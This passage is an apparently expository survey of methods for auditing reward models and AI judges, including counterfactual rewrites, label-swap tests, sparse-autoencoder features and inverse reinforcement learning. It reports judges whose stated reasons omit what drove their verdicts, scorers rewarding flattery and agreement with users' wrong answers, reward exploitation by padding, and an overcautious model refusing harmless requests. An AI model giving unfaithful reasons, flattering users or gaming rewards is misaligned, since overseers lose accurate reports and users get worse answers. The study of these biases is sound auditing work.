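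A well-measured effect may still not be an unintended criterion, because the designers may have wanted it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) addressed this by showing people the same edited pairs they used to test four reward models and three AI judges. They used double rewrites to make answers longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. For each attribute, three people rated each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided which version was better. This takes only 300 ratings per attribute, so the experiment is feasible with human scorers too.

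Models picked the version with lists 89.5% of the time, their strongest preference of the five, but people liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. The AI judges picked the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, while people were split about evenly. Length had a milder effect, and models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time.

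The length result needs some caution because making a sentence longer can also add content. In one of the team's examples, the longer version of a sentence on the benefits of exercise adds technical terms, a recommended 30 minutes a day and a claim about cortisol. A rewriter asked to shorten it would probably remove those details, so the double rewrite would count their effect as part of the effect of length.

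The human ratings also matter when developers try to fix a scorer. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on pairs in which the losing answer had been given more of one attribute. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so training them to penalise either one overcorrected.

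Auditors don't need a vote when one answer is objectively better. RM-Bench, a benchmark of right and wrong answers in different styles, tests whether a reward model still prefers the better answer when the worse one has the more elaborate style. Shinoda and colleagues ran three reward models on it, including FsfairX. The models' accuracy was 87% to 93% when the better answer had the more elaborate style, but dropped about 40 points, to 46% to 52%, when it had the plainer one, which is no better than chance.

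### Changing what surrounds the answer

AI judges allow even cleaner experiments, because an auditor can leave both answers untouched and change only what surrounds them. The simplest change is to swap their order. A judge that picks whichever answer comes first both times is responding to position. *Exploring Biases in GPT-4o, Claude, and Qwen2.5 Judgements* (2025) assigned positions at random and found a substantial position bias in all three judges. This bias mostly adds noise to training if the pipeline also randomises the order, but it consistently favours one model if the newer model's answer always comes first.

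Labels are almost as easy to change. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) showed six AI judges answers with invented labels saying that they came from an expert or an unknown source, from 1950 or 2025, or from an educated or uneducated author. They then swapped the labels and measured how much more often a judge picked an answer when it had the favoured label. They used 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts, and asked each judge for a brief reason for its choice.

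| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift in verdicts (percentage points) | Reasons mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Creative | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Education | Creative | 74 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual | 30 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Factual | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity | Factual | 3 | 46% |

The written reasons are a poor guide to what affected the verdict. Claude 3 Haiku's choice between creative texts depended heavily on the date, but its reasons never mentioned dates. Qwen3's reasons for its choices between factual answers often mentioned ethnicity, although swapping the ethnicity labels barely changed those choices. On average, labels shifted verdicts by 23 points on creative texts, where the reasons mentioned them 2% of the time, and by 18 points on factual ones, where the reasons mentioned them 10% of the time. *The Silent Judge* (2025),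 an earlier study with fewer labels, found that the reasons never mentioned them.

Some of these shifts may be justified. An explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, so a judge could reasonably mark it down, though that reason hardly applies to a story. Training pipelines seldom attach author labels to candidate answers, but a developer who relies on a judge's stated reasons to learn what it rewards could still miss its largest criterion.

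Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested length, a cue that does occur in training. They padded one of two equivalent summaries with redundant text and asked five small open models to judge the pair. Padding moved 4% to 11% of the verdicts towards the longer summary. Telling the judges to consider conciseness, along with accuracy, completeness and fluency, before deciding increased the shift to 9% to 14%. When the judges had to write notes with supporting quotations and then score from those notes alone, the shift fell to 2% or less. The study reports no confidence intervals, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the same model appears to reward different things depending on the judging procedure, so an audit should use the pipeline's own prompt.

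The rules given to a judge are part of its prompt. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues keep the answer fixed and vary the number of rules. In one example, an answer tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 finds a violation when given only a rule against regulated advice, but finds none when given OpenAI's full Model Spec, which contains the same rule. Such inconsistencies almost always make the judge more lenient, and they become more common in every model tested as the list of rules grows. A pipeline that judges answers by a long written standard may therefore enforce much less of that standard than its designers think.

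Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that a judge's trained character affected the scores it gave to identical stories. Judges favoured stories by their own character or model family only slightly. In a pipeline like DeepSeek-V4's, where the model in training is also the judge, a change in that model's character could change what it rewards.

### How far an edit generalises

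The most serious objection to all these experiments is that an edited answer may be one that no model would write. Changing the boxed answer in a correct solution from 12 to 15, for example, leaves working that still leads to 12, so a drop in score might reflect the contradiction as much as the error. Reber and colleagues found stranger cases when they changed the sentiment of neutral text. In a question about folding clothes so that they are the same size and perfectly square, the edit produced "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". Sentiment wasn't a meaningful attribute of that question, so its effect on the score isn't meaningful.

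Double rewriting doesn't fully answer this objection. The rewriter wrote both versions being compared, and applying the result to the original answers requires assuming that side effects are additive. A useful check is to compare the scores of the originals with those of the double rewrites, which should have the same attributes. In Reber and colleagues' data the two distributions differed visibly, so GPT-4o had changed more than sentiment. It is still necessary to read a sample of the rewrites, as the team did throughout.

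A single average can also hide effects that differ between kinds of prompt. Jiang and colleagues found that the same reward models ranked the 15 attributes differently on different data sets. Results also differed between edits to the winner and edits to the loser. On HelpSteer2, a collection of long answers, at least one of the 15 edits pushed the winner below the loser in 83% of comparisons, but at least one lifted the loser above the winner in only 39%. On a set of short answers to harmless requests, the pattern reversed, with 81% for the winner and 98% for the loser. An auditor should therefore report the effects of adding and removing an attribute separately for each kind of prompt.

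A small effect can decide a selection when the candidates are close, as in the autumn leaves example. *DynaCF* (2026) accounts for this by neutralising the style of the preferred answer, leaving its rival unchanged, and measuring both how far the lead changes and whether the ranking reverses. Reversals are especially important when a pipeline keeps only the top-scoring answer, but an auditor can count them only if they have the rejected answers.

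## Reading features inside the scoring model

The best argument for looking inside the reward model is that an auditor could find rules that no output has triggered yet. An auditor can learn from logs and edits only about outputs that somebody has written. Suppose a reward model adds ten points to any answer that contains a certain rare phrase. If no candidate ever contained it, the logs contain no evidence of the rule, and rewriting experiments will miss it unless the auditor happens to insert that phrase. But the rule has to be somewhere in the model's weights, so an auditor who could read them would find it.

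The last step of the calculation is easy to read. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing its final layer, which scores every possible next token, with one that outputs a single number:

r(x) = w · h(x)

Here x is the prompt with its answer. The hidden state h(x) is a list of numbers, often several thousand, that the model has computed by the last token, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The score is the sum of each number times its weight. If the hidden state in the running example held one number each for correctness, length and bold text, w would be (2, 0, 1), and reading it would complete the audit. In a real reward model the numbers have no labels and one attribute can affect many of them, so the hard part is finding combinations of numbers that correspond to something people can name.

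An AI judge has no such layer, but an auditor can use the difference between the log-probabilities of its two possible verdicts as a score. Anything outside the scorer, such as the length penalty in *Rufus-Air*, needs a separate check.

### Tracing a score back to the text

Attribution methods divide the score of one answer among its tokens. Each token enters the model as an embedding e_i, and the gradient ∂r/∂e_i measures how fast the score would change if someone nudged that embedding. The simplest attribution multiplies the gradient by the token's distance from a neutral baseline b_i, such as the embedding of a blank:

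A_i = (e_i − b_i) · ∂r/∂e_i

A gradient describes only small nudges, which can be misleading. Suppose a scorer gives one point for bold text, however much of it there is, and an answer has two bold phrases. Making either phrase slightly less bold costs nothing, so both gradients are zero and bold text seems not to matter. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the real answer:

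A_i = (e_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂r/∂e_i (b + t(e − b)) dt

Each bold phrase now gets half a point, and the attributions always add up to the answer's score minus the baseline's. The result still depends on the baseline, and the points along the path are mixtures of embeddings that don't correspond to any text.

Such a map can show an auditor that, for example, much of a score comes from a closing pleasantry, but it can't establish which attribute of the text the credit is for. Credit on a bold phrase might be for its formatting or its content, and length isn't a property of any single token. The map also covers only one answer, so it won't reveal a rule that the answer doesn't trigger.

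Researchers first used these maps on small reward functions for games and simulated worlds. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found that learned rewards often relied on incidental details of the environment. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, converted each reward function into a simpler equivalent before plotting it, because many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour. A reward model's scores for text are meaningful only relative to one another, so it is safer to attribute the difference between two answers' scores than the score of one answer.

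### Scoring every one-word answer

An auditor can score every possible answer if the answers are short enough. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* with ten open reward models, six built from Meta's Llama models and four from Google's Gemma. They asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for the Llama models and 256,000 for Gemma, including emoji and fragments of code.

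Two models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built from Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", while the one built from Llama ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. The Llama model gave its lowest scores mostly to pieces of code, but its second-lowest went to "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the rejected examples of safety training data.

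A low score for a one-word answer to an odd question gives the auditor a specific attribute to test with counterfactual pairs, one they might never have noticed in the logs. It doesn't establish that the model would mark down a sensible paragraph about gay people.

The team compared the reward models' rankings with votes from a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. In 1.8 million votes on about 7,500 items, visitors put "Black people" around 203rd, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors weren't a representative sample, and they also saw pictures. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the visitors' and 0.55 with one another's. Auditors can therefore learn little about one reward model by examining another, even if both do well on the same benchmark.

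Scoring every longer answer isn't feasible, so the team adapted an algorithm that uses gradients to swap tokens in and out. For the small Gemma model, "LOVE" scored about 4.6 as a single token, but the search found that the same word between two pairs of asterisks, the usual code for bold text, scored 9.0. Many of the other high scorers were ungrammatical strings that a language model would be unlikely to write without heavy optimisation.

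In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated where the split between "love" and "freedom" came from. They put 54 versions of the question to the same ten models and used a psychologists' word list to compare words about agency (such as "success" and "skills") with words about communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). The Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. On average, the Gemma models' ten best answers included five communion words and no agency words. The Llama models' ten best included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so they also favoured communion, but less strongly.

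The same split appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave these words before any reward training. To test whether preference data would remove it, the team trained reward models from both, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even that many didn't bring models built from Qwen into line with the other two.

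Nobody chose these criteria, and they aren't in the preference labels, because both models learned from the same labels. An auditor who studied only the labels would miss them.

### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

Movva and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on text embeddings, but an auditor who has the scorer's weights can train one on the scorer's hidden states. Its features describe what the scorer represents, and the auditor can turn off a feature and check whether the score changes.

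Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on some of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They trained autoencoders on six layers, each with about 32,000 features. Switching off every feature in turn would have been slow, so they first estimated each effect from the gradient:

change in r if feature i is removed ≈ −z_i · ∂r/∂z_i

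Here z_i is the feature's activity, and they averaged the gradient over four steps, as in integrated gradients. They then actually removed each of the 300 features with the largest estimates and reran the model. This took about 100 times less compute than doing this for all 32,000.

One feature that lowered the score responded to "I don't know", and removing that feature raised one answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features that lowered it responded to repeated text and to parts of web addresses. Several features that raised the score responded to an exchange of "Thank you" and "No problem!", and others responded to an admission that the user was right and the assistant wrong. Adding these phrases to a plain statement that Paris is the capital of France raised its score without improving the answer.

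These tests are more convincing than the features' names, because the researchers predicted which edits would raise the score and then confirmed their predictions. Still, the features only partly explained the scores. Removing them usually closed only part of the gap in score between two answers. Features that responded to film titles and famous names seemed important, but Riggs couldn't use them to change a score. The autoencoders on later layers, closest to the score, were also harder to interpret.

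Readers of the post asked whether the autoencoder had been necessary, since developers already find such quirks by reading high-scoring answers and editing them. One reader counted phrases in the training data and found that the start of a web address appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the preferred answer in 199. Anyone who had thought to count it would have found that bias without the autoencoder. Riggs replied that features also help with the edits. Someone who shortens an answer may remove its final full stop without noticing, and the features would show that a second rewarded attribute had changed.

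Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the features into the scorer. Their model, SARM, is the first half of a Llama model followed by an autoencoder, and its score is a weighted sum of feature activities:

r = Σ w_i · z_i

The larger version has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one answer. They trained the autoencoder on ordinary web text, froze it, and then trained the Llama layers and the weights w on preference data. Every score is therefore exactly the sum of the features' contributions. When they multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, the scores of good answers to safety questions rose and other scores hardly changed.

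This transparency didn't reduce accuracy. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model about twice its size. But SARM's features explain only its own scores, so a developer has to use it as the scorer to get its benefits and can't use it to audit a reward model that a pipeline has already used.

The exact sum is also only as informative as the features' names, which GPT-4o wrote after reading passages that activated each feature. It named feature 60427 "Ethical considerations", and the feature has a positive weight, as a designer would hope. Of the three example passages, one warns against asking for sensitive information by email, one proposes a discussion of equality and respect, and one is a stock closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. If the feature responds mainly to polite endings, its positive weight rewards something the designer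 didn't intend, and the name makes this harder to notice. An auditor could test this by adding the closing line to answers unrelated to ethics.

Choosing features by comparing groups of outputs has the same problem as using logs. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) trains autoencoders on a reward model and looks for features whose activity differs between normal reasoning steps and steps that receive undeserved reward. This comparison will also pick up any other differences between the two groups. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward pieces of reasoning with 1,000 low-reward ones. The high-reward ones are also longer, so a feature that separates the groups might track length, or whether the solution is finished, instead of good reasoning.

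### Removing one direction

An auditor who already suspects an attribute can look for it more simply by collecting hidden states from answers with and without it, averaging each group, and subtracting one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction p in the space of hidden states. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, this difference of means was the best method for detecting concepts, and sparse autoencoders performed worse than simple baselines. AxBench tested ordinary language models, so the result may not hold for scorers. Difference of means also needs examples of the attribute, whereas an autoencoder can help find attributes that nobody had in mind.

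Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used such directions to correct five reward models. Four were recent and the fifth was an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. For each bias they removed the part of the hidden state that lies along p:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

If the final layer is linear, this is the same as replacing the weights w with w − (w · p) p. *BiasReducer* (2026) also edits the final layer, and chooses which attributes to correct for each new data set.

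Fein and colleagues tested for length bias with school maths problems. They measured how often each model preferred a correct answer to a wrong one, then had a language model rewrite the correct answer at two to three times the length. They also measured how often each model preferred a wrong answer that the user had suggested, using only questions that the model got right without the suggestion.

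| Reward model | Prefers correct answer, concise | Prefers correct answer, wordy | Wordy, after correction | Agrees with user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 63% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 24% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 43% |

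DeBERTa's scores did not separate correct answers from incorrect ones at normal length, and mostly rewarded wordiness. The four newer models were biased against wordiness, probably because their developers had tried to train out the earlier bias. A small model produced the wordy answers in a single rewrite, so some of the drop may reflect clumsy rewriting. The correction closed most of the gap in four of the models, but barely helped Skywork-Llama-8B.

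All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with a statement that the writer was not entirely sure, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. After the correction, the penalty was under two points in every model. But the models also preferred direct correct answers to hedged ones less often. On maths questions that they got right, the three Skywork models preferred the direct answer virtually every time before the correction, and only 60% to 74% of the time after it.

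The third bias that Fein and colleagues class as correctable is position, a preference for options listed first or last. The results were less consistent than for the first two. On multiple-choice maths, the spread in DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, while Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

Correcting all three biases together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to each maths problem. Correcting for length raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, and none of the newer models' accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points. In those newer models, the correction removed a measurable length bias that had hardly affected which answers they selected.

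Agreement with the user was hard to correct. On maths questions, removing the agreement direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B increased its agreement with wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%. On questions the model had got wrong by itself, its agreement with correct suggestions fell from 96% to 28%. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, on a different benchmark, removing the direction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 37% to 16%, but it also reduced agreement with correct ones from 57% to 17%.

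The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose the hidden state has one number for correctness and one for bold text, with weights (2, 1). If the auditor's direction is exactly (0, 1), removing it takes away the point for bold text and leaves the 2 points for correctness. But if bold answers in the auditor's examples were also more often correct, the direction might come out as (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction cuts the value of a correct answer from 2 points to 0.8 and turns the 1 point for bold text into a penalty of 0.6. Agreeing with a user who is right is often a sign of a good answer, so a direction for agreement is likely to include some answer quality in the same way.

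Fein and colleagues also found that the reward models responded to the style of particular language models. All five tended to give higher scores to text to which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigned a higher probability than other language models did, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. They class this bias as resistant too, but the evidence for that is weaker, because a simple classifier could only partly recognise the style from the hidden states, and removing one direction brought the classifier close to chance in four of the five models. A developer who trains a Qwen model with one of these reward models may be rewarding it partly for writing as it already does.

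## Working back from the trained model's behaviour

An outside auditor often has only the trained model. If selection changed how that model behaves, the change is evidence of what the selection favoured. The auditor can study this change even when the scorer is no longer available, and the method is the same whether the scorer was a reward model, a judge or a crowd of voters.

The trained model also reflects the whole pipeline, including effects from outside the scorer, such as the length penalty in *Rufus-Air* and the quirk in GRPO's update rule.

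### From behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses a reward to produce behaviour. Roboticists use it when, for example, they can record a skilled driver but can't write down what good driving is.

For a language model, the behaviour is a sample of its answers. The auditor describes each answer y by a list of features φ(y), such as whether it is correct, long or bold, and assumes that the score is a weighted sum of them:

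r(y) = w · φ(y)

A model's average score then depends only on its average features, μ. If 73% of its answers are long, the entry for length in μ is 0.73. The auditor has to find the weights, w. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard ways to do this.

The maximum-margin method looks for weights under which the observed model outscores every alternative by a clear margin:

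w · μ(observed) ≥ w · μ(alternative) + 1

The margin rules out the trivial answer w = 0, under which all models score the same. Its size is arbitrary, since doubling the weights doubles every gap. In practice the auditor starts with one alternative model and, keeping the size of the weights fixed, finds the weights under which the observed model outscores it by the widest margin. The auditor then generates a new alternative that does well under those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats the process until a new alternative scores about as well as the observed model.

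This method assumes that the observed model achieves the highest possible reward. That is usually false for a language model, because developers penalise it for diverging from the reference model.

The maximum-entropy method assumes only that higher-scoring answers are more probable, with the probability growing exponentially with the score. The name refers to the principle behind it. Many distributions of answers have the right average features, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond those averages. A language model has strong habits before selection begins, so the natural version starts from the reference model:

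π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

### The implicit reward

Training with the standard objective leads to exactly this formula, if it reaches the optimum. For a single prompt, the objective is:

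Σ π(y|x) · r(x,y) − β · Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

Adding a little probability to an answer y changes this total at the rate:

r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − β

At the optimum, this rate must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for answer A than for answer B, moving some probability from B to A would raise the total. The reward minus β times the log ratio is therefore a constant for each prompt, which gives:

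r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + C(x)

The implicit reward is β times the log ratio. C(x) equals β log Z(x), and calculating it would mean adding up a term for every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the auditor compares two answers to the same prompt.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this equation to train language models without a separate reward model. The method, DPO, adjusts the language model until its implicit reward predicts the preference labels. An auditor of a DPO pipeline has no separate reward model to query or inspect, and so can look for the learned reward only in the trained model.

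The implicit reward a model learns can differ from the labels it was trained on. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) tracks this reward through 14 checkpoints of a DPO run on HH-RLHF. Late in training, the labelled winner's reward was 0.72 higher than the loser's on clean pairs. It was 0.22 lower on pairs whose labels a separate check had confirmed as contradictory, so on those pairs the model had learned to prefer the answer labelled as worse.

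The running example shows what the log ratio can recover. Suppose the developers train to the optimum with β = 1. These are four of the eight kinds of output:

| Output | Share before training | Share after training | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, bold and long | 20% | 51.5% | 0.95 |
| Correct, bold and short | 5% | 12.9% | 0.95 |
| Wrong, plain and long | 5% | 0.6% | −2.05 |
| Wrong, plain and short | 20% | 2.6% | −2.05 |

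By the auditor's estimate, correct, bold outputs score exactly 3 points higher than wrong, plain ones, whatever their length. This matches the actual scorer, which the auditor did not need to see.

An auditor without the reference model knows only how common each kind of output is after training. If the auditor assumes that all eight kinds were equally common before training, the log of each final share becomes the estimate of its reward. Long outputs then appear to earn 1.39 points more than short ones among correct answers, and 1.39 points less among wrong ones. The scorer caused neither difference, because the model already tended to write long correct answers and short wrong ones before training.

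Having the reference model isn't enough if the auditor measures the wrong features. Training raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 88%, and the shares of long and bold answers from 50% to 73% each. From those averages, the methods give the following weights:

| Method | Correct | Long | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points the scorer really gives | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum margin over the reference model, rescaled | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
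| Maximum entropy from the reference model | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, without measuring correctness | not included | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The widest margin over a single alternative comes from weighting each feature by how much its average changed, so length gets a positive weight just because it became more common. Adding more alternatives wouldn't recover the true weights. Under those weights, the trained model averages 2.5 points, while a model that always wrote correct answers in bold would average 3, which violates the maximum-margin requirement that the trained model outscore every alternative.

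A maximum entropy fit recovers the right rewards when it includes correctness as a feature. If correctness is left out, length appears to be rewarded almost as much as bold text. The same omitted-variable bias affects regressions on logs, and working back from the trained model doesn't remove it.

The method also assumes that the outsider knows β and that training reached the optimum, but these conditions rarely hold exactly. Without β, an outsider could work out from the log ratios that correctness is worth twice as much as bold text, but not how many points either one earns. Developers also usually stop training before the optimum. Finally, the log ratios can't be used to detect a rule that no training output triggered, such as a bonus for a rare phrase, because that rule could not have changed the model.

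### Testing the methods on known rewards

Researchers test these methods on real language models by training a model on a known reward, reconstructing a reward from its behaviour, and comparing the two. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Insights from the Inverse* with two small Pythia models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained both to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the scorer. To recover the reward, they added a single linear scoring layer to a frozen language model and trained the layer to score non-toxic text above toxic text, with a heavier penalty for misranked pairs.

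On 500 new sentences, half of them toxic, the reward recovered from the smaller model classified 84.2% correctly and the reward recovered from the larger model 88.5%. Both were slightly more accurate than the original scorer. This is a good result for a toxicity filter but odd for an audit, because a faithful copy of the scorer would have repeated its mistakes.

The training data also contained the answer. The team used 1,500 sentences from a public collection of comments, half toxic and half not, as perfect examples of behaviour before and after training. An auditor who didn't already know that the reward concerned toxicity couldn't have sorted the text this way.

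Joselowitz and colleagues then retrained the original models on the recovered rewards. In the smaller model, the rate of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the real reward. In the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2%. The match in the larger model is weak evidence, since the real reward had hardly changed that model. When the original training had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model did no better than chance, and retraining on it raised toxicity to 16.5%. The method can recover only what the model learned, which may be much less than the scorer rewarded.

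One run produced 60 reward models, one for each pass over the data. Several classified text about equally well, but some mainly punished toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Many rewards can fit the same behaviour, so a good fit doesn't establish that the auditor has found the right one.

For a fairer comparison, Patel and colleagues gave the original and trained models the same 20,000 prompts and treated the trained model's text as the winner in each pair. Their method gives extra weight to pairs that the current reward estimate ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They measured the distance between the recovered and real rewards after removing differences of scale, on a range from 0 (a perfect match) to 2.

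The version that best recognised toxic text had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.802, compared with 0.760 for ordinary maximum entropy. But its reward was further from the real one, at a distance of 0.822 compared with 0.709. Patel and colleagues write that this kind of reward came closest to the real one, but their table shows the opposite. The closest version, at a distance of 0.628, had an F1 score of only 0.757 and needed toxicity labels during training. Accuracy on the intended task is therefore a poor test of whether an auditor has recovered the real reward.

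### A distribution over rewards

Much the same team, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, deals with the ambiguity by estimating how plausible each possible set of weights is. The calculation begins with a bell curve centred on zero for every weight and updates it with pairs of outputs:

P(w | pairs) ∝ P(w) · Π sigmoid(α w · [φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻)])

Here y⁺ is the trained model's text, y⁻ is the original model's text for the same prompt, and α is a fixed constant. The features are numbers from inside a language model. The team split the pairs into five rounds and used the result of each round as the starting point for the next.

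The results were checked against a known toxicity classifier and, in a second experiment, a known helpfulness reward model. The recovered toxicity reward ranked the trained model's text above the original's in 75% of pairs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The recovered helpfulness reward did so in 73% of pairs with both models. When used to detect toxic text, the toxicity reward had an AUC of 0.83 with the smaller model and 0.92 with the larger.

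The pairwise figures may be high for reasons other than reduced toxicity. Before training, only about 12% to 26% of the smaller models' continuations of high-risk prompts were toxic, so in many pairs both texts were probably harmless. A reward that still picks out the trained model's text three times in four may be relying on other changes from training.

Retraining a model on the inferred reward is a harder test, because training pushes the model towards high-scoring outputs, including ones the auditor never sampled. When Bou and colleagues retrained a model on the reward inferred in the first round, it produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words by hardly saying anything. With rewards from later rounds, the text stayed coherent and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the real reward.

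The range of plausible weights also narrowed from round to round, which shows growing confidence but not necessarily growing accuracy. In the running example, an auditor who measured only length and bold text would become more and more certain that length was worth 0.99 points.

The team also inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts to test whether uncertainty about the reward could identify the outputs from those prompts. It did so with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with less than 0.6 for the toxicity classifier's score. But in a linear model, uncertainty almost automatically grows as text becomes less like the training data, and here the correlation between the two was 0.989. High uncertainty is a useful warning that a text is unfamiliar, but it doesn't show whether the scorer rewarded the keywords.

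### Reconstructing, decomposing and repairing a reward

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct the implicit reward from samples alone, without access to either model's probabilities. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and four from the reference model, then train a separate network to identify the trained model's answer:

P(answer i is the trained model's) = exp(r(x,y_i)) / Σ exp(r(x,y_j))

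The sum runs over all five answers. The best scores for this task equal the log ratio of the two models' probabilities plus a constant for each prompt, so the network learns the implicit reward without anyone calculating Z(x).

The team tested this on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models, using about 50,000 prompts for each. The rank correlation between reconstructed and real scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but the results table lists it as the maximum.) The two rewards ranked the same answer higher in 84% to 88% of pairs. The team also retrained the original model on the reconstructed reward. In 46% to 49% of comparisons, GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to those of the model trained on the real reward, so the two were nearly indistinguishable.

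These are the strongest results of the experiments described here, and they cover much more varied rewards than toxicity. But an auditor could report a correlation of 0.89 and still miss the unintended criterion that the audit was meant to find. In the running example, a reconstruction that rewarded correctness and ignored bold text would also have a rank correlation of 0.89 with the real scores.

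Beigi and colleagues examined the reconstruction by training a sparse autoencoder on its last hidden layer. They then looked for features whose contribution to the scores of answers known to exploit the reward was more than two standard deviations above normal. For a reward with a length bias, they found 22 such features. Eight responded to wordy elaboration, six to restatement, five to unnecessary caveats and three to padding with lists. These features are more informative than a single coefficient for length because they distinguish the ways an answer can become longer.

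The features also detected exploitative answers better than simpler checks. On the length bias, their AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.79 for a rule designed for that bias. However, finding the features takes roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the exploit. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method when nobody has anticipated the problem.

They tried four repairs, each of which trains the model further:

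- Remove the suspect features from the reconstructed reward.
- Turn their contribution into a penalty.
- Set a ceiling on how much they may contribute on average.
- Sample 16 answers per prompt, keep the one that scores best under the penalised reward, and fine-tune on those that pass a filter.

In a model that had become too cautious, the penalty reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is good evidence that the features can steer the model, but weaker evidence about the original scorer, since penalising stock refusal phrases would probably reduce refusals whatever had caused them.

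A recovered reward would be easier to read if it were ordinary code. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) have a language model write Python functions that give expert behaviour high scores and other behaviour low ones, then revise the functions using the cases they score wrongly. This worked on simulated robots, mazes and phone tasks. The researchers didn't try it on language-model training, where the relevant traits, such as flattery, are much harder to define in code than a robot's speed.

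### How well implicit rewards generalise

An auditor with both models' probabilities can calculate an implicit reward for any text, including text that neither model would write. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give reasons to be careful about using this reward in place of the missing scorer to score edited answers. They trained pairs of reward models from the same language models, with the same preference data. The explicit version had the usual final layer that outputs a score, while the implicit version used the log ratio.

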